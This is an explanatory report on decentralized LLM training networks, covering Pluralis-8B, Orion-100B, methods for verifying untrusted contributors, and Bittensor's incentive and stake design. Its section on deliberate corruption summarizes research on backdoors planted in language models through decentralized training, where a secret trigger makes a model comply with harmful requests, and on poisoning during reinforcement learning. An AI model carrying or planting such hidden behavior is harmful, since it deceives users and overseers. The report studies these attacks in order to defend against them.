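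Machines keep no intermediate results between the forward and backward passes, so they need less memory and are easier to replace, but they have to do some of the work twice. In the forward pass, the trainer can choose any machine in a stage and favors fast ones that aren't busy. In the backward pass, it returns to the same machines, because other copies of the same layers have slightly different weights. When Avraham and colleagues tested this with a billion-parameter model, choosing machines at random for the backward pass raised the prediction error by about 0.4 after 8,000 updates, a large difference at that point in training.

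Each trainer handles one text at a time, so Pluralis ran about 745 of them to keep the GPUs busy. Once the machines in a stage had together processed 2,048 texts, or 8.4 million tokens, each machine updated its weights using only the texts it had processed itself. This happened about every 50 seconds.

The copies of a stage average 5 percent of their weights every 20 updates to keep from drifting apart. They choose a different 5 percent each time, so a full cycle takes 400 updates, or about five and a half hours. Sending all of a layer's roughly 310 million weights at 200 megabits per second would take 50 seconds, while sending 5 percent takes 2.5 seconds. Training continues during the exchange. This works because weights change slowly, so a slightly late average is still useful, whereas a gradient applies only to the step that produced it.

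Overwriting a machine's weights with a late average would erase what the machine had learned in the meantime. Agora instead calculates

new weight = current weight + (average − weight when the exchange began).

If a weight was 1.00 when the exchange began, has since grown to 1.03, and the average comes back as 0.98, the new value is 1.01.

A newcomer's weights are out of date by the time it finishes downloading them. It spends 400 updates receiving averages without influencing them, then another 100 processing text that doesn't yet count. At 50 seconds per update, the 500 updates take about seven hours.

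Avraham and colleagues also used the billion-parameter model to test how well the system tolerated uneven workloads and missed averaging rounds. Training suffered no lasting harm when some machines did ten times as much work as others. But learning slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85 percent of the expected machines completed a round, and recovered after the failing machines had left. Machines that fail two out of three rounds therefore shut themselves down.

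### The Pluralis-8B run

Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens from May 14 to June 23, 2026. The run processed about seven times as many tokens per day as Node0. It used 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, about a sixteenth of Covenant-72B's total.

176 operators ran 330 outside nodes, with at most about 60 admitted at a time. The nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, and an average stay lasted about three days. The system handled this turnover well. When many contributors left at once about two-thirds of the way through, the training error rose but recovered within a few thousand updates.

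Clients at 612 internet addresses tried to join, and Pluralis admitted 208 of them after a median wait of 5.8 hours. The paper also counts 3.3 million join requests, but most were automatic retries.

Two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, made up 55 percent of the contributors' nodes over the whole run, and Avraham and colleagues describe the hardware as predominantly consumer GPUs. By late June, however, the two cards' share of the machines online had fallen to about 40 percent, and the most common model was the L40S, a data-center card. The median node had 504 gigabytes of RAM, far more than a gaming PC normally has, so many of the gaming cards were probably in servers too. The run shows that individual consumer-grade GPUs can train a model together, but it is weaker evidence that computers in people's homes can.

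Network delay would also put home computers at a disadvantage. Contributors with a delay of less than 20 milliseconds processed an average of 98 batches per minute, compared with 58 for those with a delay of 60 to 80 milliseconds. Bandwidth above the required 200 megabits per second made no difference. Delay may not explain the whole gap, because the machines with short delays also tended to have different GPUs.

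### How much of the computing outsiders supplied

Avraham and colleagues don't state what share of the computing came from outsiders, but their measurements from the middle of the run allow an estimate. The last column below is the advertised speed of each stage's GPUs multiplied by the fraction of that speed they achieved.

| Stage | Machines | Advertised speed (trillion operations per second) | Share of the arithmetic done |
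|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 8 from Pluralis | 4,030 | 16% |
| Five body stages | 20 from Pluralis, about 60 from outsiders | 27,658 | 56% |
| Tail | 16 from Pluralis | 8,061 | 29% |

Outsiders could join only the body stages, so they did at most 56 percent of the arithmetic. If Pluralis used the same type of GPU in the body stages as in the head and tail, outsiders supplied about 44 percent of the network's capacity and did about 35 percent of its arithmetic. Their share of the arithmetic over the whole run may be lower, because trainers favored machines that responded quickly and Pluralis did the first 5,000 of the 60,000 updates alone.

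### What the 63 percent compares

According to Avraham and colleagues, Agora reached 63 percent of the efficiency of a centralized system. They measured efficiency by dividing the tokens processed per second by the GPUs' combined advertised speed, which gave 4.2 tokens per trillion operations. The baseline was Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, training on a cluster of H100s with standard software.

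This is a good result for machines on the public internet, but data-center machines raised the average. The data-center GPUs in Pluralis's head and tail achieved 36 to 39 percent of their advertised speed, while those in the body stages achieved only about 20 percent, partly because Pluralis deliberately kept spare machines there. The comparison also leaves out the computers that ran the 745 trainers, and it measures how many tokens the system processed, not how much the model learned from them.

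To test how well Pluralis-8B learned, Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model on a conventional cluster. The reference model's error was only slightly lower, so churn and mixed hardware seem to have done little harm. But it used the same compression and sparse averaging as Pluralis-8B, and it ran for only 27,000 updates. The comparison therefore can't show how much those methods impair learning, which Janson and colleagues dispute with Pluralis.

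Pluralis also ended the Pluralis-8B run early, after 60,000 of the 154,900 updates it had scheduled to cover the entire 1.3-trillion-token dataset. Developers normally lower the learning rate toward zero by the end of training, which usually improves the model noticeably. By calculation, the learning rate was still above 60 percent of its peak when this run ended.

### Orion-100B tested speed at a larger scale

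The company Macrocosmos has split a much larger model among participants. Its system, IOTA, grew out of a Bittensor competition in which each participant trained a separate model. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) proposed that participants train one model together, with an orchestrator assigning the layers. Macrocosmos opened a 15-billion-parameter run to anyone in June 2025. According to Cruz's *Orion-100B*, overload and attacks brought the run down almost immediately, and the team spent most of the following year experimenting on a model a tenth of that size.

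Orion-100B, which Macrocosmos announced in June 2026, avoided most of these difficulties. The company divided a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 slices and kept three copies of each on 48 rented A100 GPUs. All the GPUs were in five data centers in the United States, although Cruz calls the infrastructure "globally distributed". Outsiders could not contribute machines. Macrocosmos compressed the results passed between slices with ResBM, which places a small trainable network at the end of each slice to shrink them and another at the start of the next to expand them. This reduced each transfer from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2.

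| | Node0 | Pluralis-8B | Orion-100B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.5 billion | 8.6 billion | 100 billion |
| Training tokens | 36 billion | 500 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 5 | 58 | 0.01 |
| Duration | More than 3 weeks | 40 days | About 2 days |
| Open to outsiders | Yes | Yes, about 60 at a time | No |

Macrocosmos stopped the Orion-100B run after 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost, so it did not produce a finished model. Cruz describes the run as a demonstration that the system works. A common rule of thumb is to train on at least 20 tokens per parameter, or 2 trillion tokens for a model of this size. That would take seven years at Orion's speed of about 9,000 tokens per second.

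The run did show that a model of this size can train across separate sites at a reasonable speed for the hardware. Cruz puts it at 65 percent of the speed of GPUs in one place, counting only the training periods. These lasted 100 minutes on average, and each was followed by 22 minutes of synchronization. Including those pauses lowers the figure to about 53 percent. Cruz expects longer training periods to make the pauses almost negligible, but the run did not test this.

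Cruz also argues that Orion is cheaper to join than Covenant-72B. One full copy of Orion's model needs 16 A100s, which cost about $20 an hour in total, while a Covenant node costs about $50 an hour. But by Nvidia's specifications, the Covenant node's eight B200s are together more than three times as fast as the 16 A100s, so each unit of computing costs less on them. Splitting the model lets someone take part with one GPU for $1.25 an hour, but it doesn't necessarily make the training cheaper.

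### Weights that no participant can assemble

Money is also the reason Pluralis wants to keep models in slices after training. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), its founder, Alexander Long, compared volunteer computing with Bitcoin. At its brief peak, Folding@home's volunteer network had less than a hundredth of the capacity of the GPUs Meta planned to buy in 2024. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, has assembled far more hardware than any company. A training network could attract similar investment if contributors earned money from the finished model, but people have little reason to pay for a model they can copy.

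No contributor to a pipeline-parallel run receives the whole model, so a network could charge for access and share the income. But someone could leave and rejoin repeatedly until they had collected every slice. This is a realistic concern because more than half of the clients admitted to Pluralis-8B came back at least once. Outsiders in that run never received the model's head or tail, but a fully open network would have to hand those out too.

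*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2025) proposes making slices from different times incompatible. In a simplified example, a model has two slices of one weight each. The first multiplies its input by 2 and the second multiplies the result by 3, so the model multiplies by 6. The network picks a random number, say 5, multiplies the first weight by it and divides the second by it. The weights become 10 and 0.6, and the model still multiplies by 6. Later the network does the same with 4, and the weights become 40 and 0.15. An attacker who took the first slice before this change and the second slice after it has 10 and 0.15, which multiply to 1.5 instead of 6.

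A real model uses random matrices instead of random numbers. For vectors of 5,120 numbers, each matrix has 26 million entries, so guessing it is infeasible. The machines on either side of a boundary apply the change and then delete the matrix. Newcomers must wait long enough that they can't collect slices from two consecutive changes.

Long and colleagues tested this on two models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text almost exactly as well as before. With a change every 30 seconds, inference took 3 percent longer and needed 10 percent more GPU memory, and training took 1.6 percent longer. They also tried, as an attacker might, to repair a mismatched set of slices with further training. This took at least 60 percent of the tokens needed to train the model from scratch, so stolen slices still have some value, but probably not enough to justify the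 effort.

The protection assumes that an attacker controls only a small share of the machines, because someone with a machine in every stage at the same time would have a matching set of slices. It also assumes that there are few copies of each slice, since each additional copy is another opportunity to obtain it. Pluralis-8B had about 16 copies of each body stage. The method also does not prevent customers from training their own model on the answers they pay for.

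Splitting the model into slices also doesn't protect it from the network's operator. Avraham and colleagues write that with Agora "no single party ever possesses the full weights", but Pluralis ran machines in all seven stages and regularly saved copies of the weights, so it could have assembled all of Pluralis-8B. If a future network did keep the full weights from everyone, its users would lose the model when the network closed or turned them away. By contrast, anyone with enough hardware can keep running Covenant-72B from its published weights.

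## Checking work done by unknown participants

The Covenant-72B training run accepted updates from at least 70 accounts without requiring their owners to be identified, and the Pluralis-8B run accepted work from 330 machines that Pluralis did not own. A company that trains in its own data center can assume that its machines follow instructions, apart from occasional faults, but an open network can't assume this about participants' machines, especially if it pays for contributions.

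A participant can let the network down in four ways:

- Doing no work. The participant claims a reward but sends nothing, or sends numbers that took no effort to produce.
- Doing cheaper work. A node might run a smaller model than it promised, round the weights to fewer bits or train on less text.
- Copying. The participant submits someone else's update, or registers several accounts and submits the same update from each.
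- Corrupting the model. The participant does real work, but in order to damage the model or plant some behavior in it.

Participants can save money by doing no work, doing it more cheaply than they should, or copying someone else's, so a network can deter them by making these practices unprofitable. This may not deter someone who wants to corrupt a model, because they may be willing to pay to do it.

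### Why repeating the work is not enough

A network could give every job to two participants and compare the results, as a Petals client can, but this doubles the computation and doesn't show which participant is wrong when they disagree. Using three participants and accepting the majority result triples the computation, and a person who controls two of the three accounts can still get a false result accepted.

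Honest machines also get slightly different results from the same calculation. Computers round after every addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions, as Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues explain in *Verde* (2025). Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. GPUs divide long sums among thousands of small processors, and different GPU types divide them differently. The discrepancies are usually tiny, but one can change which word a model chooses, and the two machines' texts diverge from then on.

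A checker therefore has to tolerate small differences, force every machine to add in the same order, or avoid repeating the work altogether.

### Gauntlet: does the update help?

Gauntlet, the scoring system behind Covenant-72B, doesn't repeat the work. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, first used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A validator tries out a node's update and calculates

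score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ).

Here L is the model's prediction error on a small sample of text, θ the current weights, Δ the node's update and β a small step size. A positive score means the update improves the model. The validator only has to run the model on the sample before and after the update, which takes far less computation than the training that produced it.

Because scores fluctuate a lot from round to round, Gauntlet ranks the updates that a validator tests in the same round and keeps a running rating for each node, much like a chess rating. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, validators could test five nodes per round, and the network combined the updates of the 15 nodes with the best overall scores.

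To catch copying, Gauntlet assigns each node its own text to train on. The validator then measures how much the node's update reduces the model's error on that text and on other text. Suppose the error starts at 2.500, and the update lowers it to 2.496 on the assigned text but only to 2.498 on the other text. The larger improvement suggests that the node trained on its assigned text. A copied update would show no such advantage on the copier's text, because it was trained on another node's text. A single comparison is weak evidence, so validators average the results over many rounds. Lidin and colleagues report that in Covenant-72B, a node received a negative score if its update helped more on other text.

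Validators also run quicker checks on more nodes, testing whether an update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether a few of the node's weights match the validator's own. Each failure cuts the node's current score by a quarter, so five in a row would leave it with less than a quarter of its original score. Finally, the software rescales the updates before averaging them, so that no node can dominate the average by sending enormous numbers. Covenant-72B based this rescaling on the median size of the updates.

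Gauntlet measures how useful an update is, and a node may depart from the standard training program if doing so produces a better update. In a simulation, a node that trained on twice as much text earned a clearly higher rating, while the rating of a node three rounds behind fell. But the score reflects average error on ordinary text, so a harmful change that appears only in unusual situations would barely affect it. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behavior may go undetected and that a node can do damage before its rating falls. Participants also have to trust the validators. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the most stake supplied the list of nodes whose updates counted.

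### TOPLOC: a fingerprint of the model

Inference is easier to check than training because the customer has asked for a particular model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes Prime Intellect's method for detecting whether a node ran a different model. For every 32 tokens it generates, the node records the 128 largest numbers in the output of the model's last layer and encodes them in 258 bytes. For an 8-billion-parameter model, storing the layer's full output for the same 32 tokens would take about 262,000 bytes.

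The checker runs the promised model on the finished text and compares its numbers with the participant's. This is much faster than generating the text, because the checker already has all the tokens and can process them together. *INTELLECT-2* reports that checking is up to 100 times as fast as generation.

TOPLOC uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least. In a test with 2,000 prompts, the exponent, which determines a number's rough size, was identical for 99.5 percent of the 128 largest numbers but for only 91.5 percent of all 4,096. The checker allows up to 38 of the 128 exponents to differ, and also compares the remaining digits. The tests left a wide gap on either side of that limit:

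| Difference between the node and the checker | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Software for one part of the calculation | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

Creating the fingerprints took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and Ong and colleagues found no false alarms or missed cases in these tests. But they expect small changes, such as slight fine-tuning, to be much harder to detect. The difference between 8-bit and 16-bit calculation is also small enough to cause mistakes when the machines differ.

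A larger gap is that the fingerprint doesn't show which model generated the text. A node could generate the text with a smaller model, then run it through the promised model once to produce a valid fingerprint. *INTELLECT-2* describes a separate check on how nodes picked their tokens.

### Verde: finding the first disagreement

Verde, from the company Gensyn, gives the same job to at least two providers and investigates only if their results differ. It works for both training and inference. The investigator, called the referee, can be the customer and needs only a modest computer. For a training job, the procedure is as follows:

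1. Each provider saves copies of the model at intervals and sends the referee a hash of each copy. A hash is a short code that changes if any number in the copy changes.
2. The referee finds the first hash on which the providers disagree. They repeat only that stretch of training, saving copies more often, until the dispute concerns a single training step.
3. The providers send hashes for every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
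4. If they started it with the same inputs but got different outputs, the referee recalculates that operation and rejects the provider who got it wrong.

Suppose the job has 8,000 steps and the providers send 20 hashes at a time. The first round narrows the dispute to 400 steps, the second to 20 and the third to one. Each provider repeats about 5 percent of the training, and the referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources it takes to run the model.

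The correct result always wins if at least one provider is honest. But if all of them return the same wrong result, nobody investigates because there is no dispute.

Verde also requires honest machines to produce exactly the same results. Gensyn wrote replacement software that makes GPUs add numbers in a fixed order, which limits how much they can do in parallel. With this software, training a 1-billion-parameter model took 67 percent longer on an A100, so two providers would use 3.3 times as much GPU time as one ordinary run. On a T4, an older and smaller card, it took 374 percent longer. Arun and colleagues tested only single GPUs using 32-bit numbers and left training across several GPUs to future work. Large models need many GPUs and usually train with 16-bit numbers, which GPUs process faster, so the slowdown would probably be greater for them.

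### How large a deposit makes cheating unprofitable

A network can avoid most of this work by checking only a random sample of jobs. To make up for the low chance of getting caught, it can require participants to lock up a deposit and take it from anyone it catches cheating.

Suppose a job pays $1. Doing it honestly costs $0.80 in GPU time, while running a smaller model costs $0.10, so cheating saves $0.70. The network checks 1 percent of jobs, and anyone it catches loses both the payment and a deposit of D dollars. Cheating is unprofitable if the expected loss exceeds the saving:

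0.01 × (D + 1) > 0.70

If the network checks 1 percent of jobs, the deposit must therefore be more than $69. Checking 5 percent would lower that to $13, while checking 0.1 percent would raise it to $699. The reliability of the check matters just as much. If it detected only half of the cheating it examined, the deposit at a 1 percent checking rate would have to be $139.

These figures assume that the penalty arrives before the next job. A node that cheats on 1,000 jobs while the checks are pending saves $700 but can lose its $69 deposit only once. The deposit therefore has to cover all the work a node can do before the penalty arrives, which makes it harder for people with little money to join.

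Deposits are also much less effective against sabotage. If corrupting a model is worth $10,000 to someone and the chance of detection is 1 percent, the deposit must be about $1 million to deter them.

Checkers also need a reason to keep checking. If everyone is honest, checking looks like a waste of money, but once the checkers stop, cheating becomes profitable again. *Proof of Sampling* (2024) cites earlier work which found that participants in most existing decentralized systems do best by cheating some of the time. It proposes random checks that, under certain assumptions, make honesty always the most profitable choice.

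*EigenAI* (2026) describes two levels of checking for inference. A few randomly selected nodes can repeat a calculation with little computing, but they cannot punish anyone. If someone formally disputes a result, a committee selected according to stake repeats the work, and at least two-thirds must agree. A node that returned a false result loses its deposit, which the network shares among the challengers and the committee. This pays people to look for cheating, but anyone with enough stake could decide the outcome of a dispute.

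### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

In principle, a provider can use cryptography to prove that its result is correct, without anyone having to repeat the calculation or trust a committee. The provider's computer produces a short mathematical proof along with the result, and anyone can check the proof quickly. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps chosen information secret, such as the weights of a private model.

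Producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the original task, according to Arun and colleagues. They cite about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a neural network with only 125 million parameters. Proof methods may have improved since that estimate in early 2025, but even after a hundredfold improvement, proving a task would still take far more computing than doing it twice.

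Checking work with secure hardware takes much less computation. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area designed to prevent the machine's owner from reading or altering what happens inside. The chip signs an attestation, a statement identifying the program, and the customer checks the signature. *EigenAI* requires committee members to repeat disputed work inside enclaves.

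An attestation shows which program ran, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that the owner hasn't found a way to break into the enclave. It also doesn't show whether the program received good data. Since gaming PCs lack the necessary hardware, a volunteer network that required attestations would exclude many of the home computers it was meant to use.

### One person with many accounts

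Most of these defenses are vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many participants. Verde's guarantee offers no protection if the same person runs both providers, and a committee's members are not independent if one person controls several of them.

Networks that don't identify people try to make extra accounts unprofitable, for example by requiring a deposit for each one. Gauntlet assigns texts to each account, which helps it detect accounts that submit identical updates. It also squares scores before dividing the rewards, which favors one strong node over many weak ones. If someone's GPUs could earn 10 points as one node or 1 point each as ten nodes, the squared scores would total 100 for the single node and 10 for the ten nodes.

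None of this reveals how many people are behind the accounts, so someone could still rejoin under new names to collect every slice of a model. Long and colleagues consider central identity checks and cryptography as remedies, but conclude that both would impose new restrictions and require too many resources at scale.

### Agora screens participants at the door

Pluralis used a central gatekeeper for Agora, called the Authorizer. It checks nodes before they join, whereas the other defenses examine the work nodes submit. According to Avraham and colleagues, it checks a machine's memory and connection, whether other nodes can reach it, and whether it runs an unmodified copy of the software. Participants also have to sign in, so that Pluralis can later ban a single machine or every machine belonging to that identity.

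The Authorizer then issues a digitally signed credential that contains the node's identity and an expiry date. Nodes check each other's credentials directly, so the Authorizer takes no part in the training. The operator removes a node by not renewing its credential.

This approach adds almost no overhead per unit of work, but it verifies very little of the work. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that once a node has joined, the operator has no direct way to confirm that it is doing what it should. They rely on the statistics nodes report and on the shared directory nodes use to find each other. A skilled owner could probably also get past the software check, since the owner controls the machine.

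Even nodes that have already joined depend on the Authorizer, because their credentials expire. A long shutdown of the service would presumably stop the whole run.

### Corrupting a model on purpose

Researchers have studied deliberate corruption, often called poisoning, mostly in small models. Crude sabotage can wreck a training run. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) trained a 600-million-parameter model in slices on 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. Without a defense, the final prediction error rose from 3.82 to as much as 11.8. Some sabotage did its damage within a few steps, too quickly for occasional random checks to catch in time.

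Their defense, developed at Pluralis, places trusted checkers between the slices. The checkers compare each result with a running average of earlier ones and ban workers whose results repeatedly look abnormal. This kept the error between 3.81 and 3.99. The defense caught most of the attackers but missed all of them in four of the 24 kinds of sabotage tested, where the error ended 2 to 4.5 percent above normal. Dolatabadi and colleagues may be too generous in regarding the effect of undetected attacks as limited, since making up for even a 1 percent higher error takes substantial extra computing. In a larger test with 4 billion parameters, the defense caught 69 percent of the attackers, and the error was about 1 percent higher than without an attack.

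These results depend on honest participants running the first and last slices and making up a majority in every other slice, and on everyone behaving honestly during an initial period. Pluralis-8B had about 16 machines in each of its middle stages, so a person with eight accounts in one stage could have broken the honest majority. The Authorizer made this harder by deciding where each newcomer went.

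Planting hidden behavior is more worrying because the model can still appear to work normally. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model split into four slices, one of which an attacker controlled. The finished model answered 94 percent of harmful requests that contained a secret trigger, compared with about 20 percent for a model trained without the attack. Its error on ordinary text hardly changed, so a check like Gauntlet's would have had little to detect. Further safety training reduced the attack's success rate only to about 60 percent. They did not test any defense designed to stop the attack.

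Reinforcement learning is also vulnerable when participants learn from each other's answers, because malicious participants can plant content in the answers they share. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) reports experiments in which a quarter of the participants were malicious. In the most successful attack, nearly all of the honest participants' answers contained the planted content within about 40 rounds.

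Blagoev and colleagues also tested two defenses against four types of attack. The first checked whether the shared model was likely to have produced each token, and it stopped two of the four. The second used a larger model to review the answers. It stopped the same two and eventually reversed a third, but it also rejected about a quarter of good answers in a separate test. Neither prevented an attack that made answers needlessly long. They did not test attacks designed to get around the defenses. They expect exact recalculation to work much better if everyone uses the same model and can reproduce its output to the last bit.

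### Which failures are cheap to catch

Simple checks and assigned texts catch missing work and direct copies with little computation. Fingerprints also need little computation to reveal that a node used a smaller model for inference, and a deposit makes this substitution unprofitable even if the network checks only a few jobs. In training, a node that processes less text than it should is harder to identify, but Gauntlet can still pay it less if its updates are less useful.

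Checks that need little computation catch deliberate corruption only when it visibly damages the model. A saboteur can plant hidden behavior that leaves the average error almost unchanged. Repeating the calculation exactly is the most reliable way to detect this, but it takes several times as much computation as the training itself and does not yet work for large models. For now, an open network can keep out freeloaders without knowing who they are, but protection against a patient saboteur still depends largely on trusted checkers or a gatekeeper who can refuse participants.

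## Paying contributors: how Bittensor works and who controls it

Gauntlet decided whose updates counted in the Covenant-72B run, and Bittensor paid the people who supplied them. Bittensor's token, TAO, is the largest AI-focused cryptocurrency by market value, according to FalconX. *Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer* (Weiss, 2025) reports that Jacob Steeves founded the network in 2019 to apply Bitcoin's mechanics to AI. Bittensor pays people for AI work instead of the computations that Bitcoin pays for, which secure the currency.

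The network has 128 subnets, each a separate market for one task, such as training a model or answering prompts. A subnet's owner defines the task and how to score it. Miners supply the computing power or model output, and validators test it and send their scores to the blockchain. TAO holders who run no machines can stake their tokens with a validator for a share of its earnings.

### How the money reaches miners

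According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, the blockchain creates 0.5 TAO every 12 seconds, about 3,600 a day, and will never issue more than 21 million. The rate halved in December 2025. Bittensor's *Root Reborn* (2026) implies a price of about $190 per TAO in July, which would make a day's new TAO worth around $680,000.

Miners don't receive this TAO directly. Each subnet has its own token, and a pool containing both currencies lets people exchange one for the other. In August 2026, the pool of a subnet called Targon held 136,635 TAO and 2,413,022 Targon tokens, so one token cost about

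136,635 / 2,413,022 = 0.057 TAO.

Anyone who invests in Targon adds TAO to the pool and takes Targon tokens out, which raises the token's price. The blockchain adds some of the new TAO to the pool along with new Targon tokens, and uses the rest to buy tokens from the pool. Both sources of TAO help miners sell the tokens they earn.

Targon's participants earned one new token per block. Every 360 blocks, or 72 minutes, the blockchain gave 18 percent of the 360 new tokens to the subnet's owner, 41 percent to miners, and 41 percent to validators and their backers. The miners' 147.6 tokens were worth about 8.4 TAO, or $1,600, although selling them all at once would have lowered the price. Since October 2026, subnet owners have been able to change these percentages. They can take up to 33 percent but must leave miners at least 33 percent, according to Bittensor's *Releases*.

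### Investors now decide which subnets get funding

Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators voted on how to divide new TAO among the subnets. Each validator's voting power depended on its stake, so a far smaller group effectively made the decision, as FalconX points out. *Dynamic TAO*, the design paper for the replacement system, calls the old system "apathetic" and "oligarchic". The new system introduced the subnet tokens and gave more TAO to subnets whose tokens had higher prices.

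Bittensor has changed the rule three more times since then.

| Period | What determined a subnet's share of new TAO |
|---|---|
| Until February 2025 | Votes by the 64 largest validators |
| February to November 2025 | The price of its token |
| November 2025 to June 2026 | TAO that investors put in, minus TAO they took out |
| June to July 2026 | The price of its token, reduced if it withheld miners' pay |
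| Since July 27, 2026 | The same, with a further reduction for less valuable subnets |

*TAO Flow Injections* justified the November 2025 rule by arguing that prices reflect past investment, so a subnet that investors were abandoning could still collect large rewards. But the new rule also gave subnets a reason to pay their miners less, because miners sell the tokens they earn and those sales counted as money leaving the subnet. On April 16, 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were withholding at least 99 percent of their miners' pay, according to FalconX.

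The current rule penalizes this, but Taostats' *The emission gate (spec 440)* still counted 35 subnets that withheld everything on July 27. The "emission gate" in the title is a formula that multiplies each subnet's share, s, by

1 / (1 + (θ/s)³),

where θ is a threshold, currently the 32nd-highest share. A subnet exactly at the threshold keeps half its share. One with twice the threshold keeps 89 percent, and one with half of it keeps only 11 percent. The blockchain then scales up what is left so that it still hands out the full 0.5 TAO.

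The developers wanted to stop rewarding idle subnets. Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) calculates that the gate would raise the top eight subnets' combined share from 32.8 to 52.7 percent.

### How validators' scores become pay

Within each subnet, a rule called Yuma Consensus turns validators' scores into pay. Each validator's scores for all the miners add up to 1, so a score of 0.6 means that a miner should get 60 percent of the miners' pay. According to Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, the rule finds, for each miner, the highest score that validators with at least half the stake matched or exceeded, and cuts any higher score to that level.

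Suppose three validators score the same miner:

| Validator | Share of stake | Score | Score after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 35% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 25% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Only C, with 25 percent of the stake, supports 0.9. A and C both support 0.6, and together they have 65 percent. The rule therefore cuts C's score to 0.6 and weights each score by stake:

0.40 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.565

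Without the cut, the result would have been 0.64. The blockchain calculates this figure for every miner and divides the miners' pay in proportion.

The rule also reduces C's own earnings. According to Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* (2025), neither the miner nor the validator earns anything for the part of a score above the limit. This discourages validators from favoring their friends, but it rewards them for agreeing with each other, whether or not they judge the work well.

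### A majority can cut off a miner's pay

The rule lowers scores that are too high but doesn't raise scores that are too low. Suppose A changes its score to 0. B and C still have 60 percent of the stake, and the highest level they both support is 0.5. The miner's result falls by almost half, to 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.30, but A can't reduce it to zero.

If A had 51 percent of the stake, it could stop a miner from earning anything, however good the miner's work was, by giving it a score of 0. The other validators would have only 49 percent between them, which is too little to support a higher score, so the blockchain would cut their scores for that miner to 0. A could do this to every miner in the subnet except its own, which would then collect all the miners' pay.

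Bittensor promises protection only against dishonest minorities, and that protection depends on honest validators scoring work consistently. In its simulations, honest participants with 60 percent of the stake had to do 60 percent of the useful work to keep that share when validators' scores varied little, and 73 percent when the scores varied widely.

An attacker can control a subnet with a majority in that subnet alone. A validator's stake there includes the subnet's own tokens in full, but each TAO staked across the whole network counts as only 0.18 of a token. At the August price, one TAO bought almost 18 Targon tokens. Those tokens carried nearly 100 times as much weight in Targon as the TAO would have if staked across the whole network, though the TAO would have counted in every subnet.

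### A few wallets held most of the stake

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) is the most detailed study of who holds the stake. It analyzes daily records of 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets active at the time, from March 2023 to February 2025. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, a competing decentralized-AI company.

| Measure | Stake | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 1% of wallets, median subnet | 90% | 24% |
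| Range across subnets | 38% to almost 100% | 12% to 57% |
| Average Gini coefficient | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Average Herfindahl–Hirschman index | 0.138 | 0.062 |

A Gini coefficient of 0 means all wallets hold the same amount, and 1 means one wallet holds everything. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of the wallets' shares. A value of 0.138 corresponds to about seven wallets of equal size, and 0.062 to about sixteen. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets held 51 percent of the stake. Stake was less concentrated in older subnets and in those with more wallets.

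A miner's pay does not depend on its own stake, and stake is less concentrated when only validators are counted. The top 1 percent of validators still held 66 percent of validator stake in the median subnet. But one person can own several wallets, and a validator can have many backers. The crypto exchange Kraken, for example, was the second-largest validator by network-wide TAO stake in April 2026, according to FalconX.

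Lui and Sun also conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality, but their evidence is weaker. Miners' rewards were strongly correlated with their stake (0.5 to 0.8) and only weakly with a measure called trust (0.1 to 0.3). Bittensor's formula defines trust as the fraction of a miner's score that remains after the cut, so trust measures whether validators agree. A miner they all considered equally bad would have perfect trust. The correlation with stake may also arise because miners who earn more can accumulate more stake.

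Lui and Sun's data end the day before subnet tokens launched. No equally thorough study covers the new system, but ownership is clearly still concentrated. In May 2026, FalconX found that the 20 to 50 largest holders owned most of the circulating tokens in many subnets. Lui and Sun suggest limiting how much of each wallet's stake counts, which made a majority harder to assemble in their tests. A large holder could avoid the limit by splitting tokens among several wallets, which is known as a Sybil attack.

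### Chutes works, but mostly on subsidies

Chutes, the inference service on subnet 64, is the best test of whether these payments produce something useful. Its customers send requests to open-weight models that run on miners' GPUs. In March 2026, Chutes received 14.4 percent of new TAO, the most of any subnet, according to the crypto exchange MEXC.

People certainly used Chutes. TAO Daily's *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes' Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens* reports a peak of about 160 billion tokens in one day. The blog Own Your Mind calls it misleading to quote that figure without comparing it with other public data. Outsiders can't check the figure on the blockchain, because it records payments but not customers' requests.

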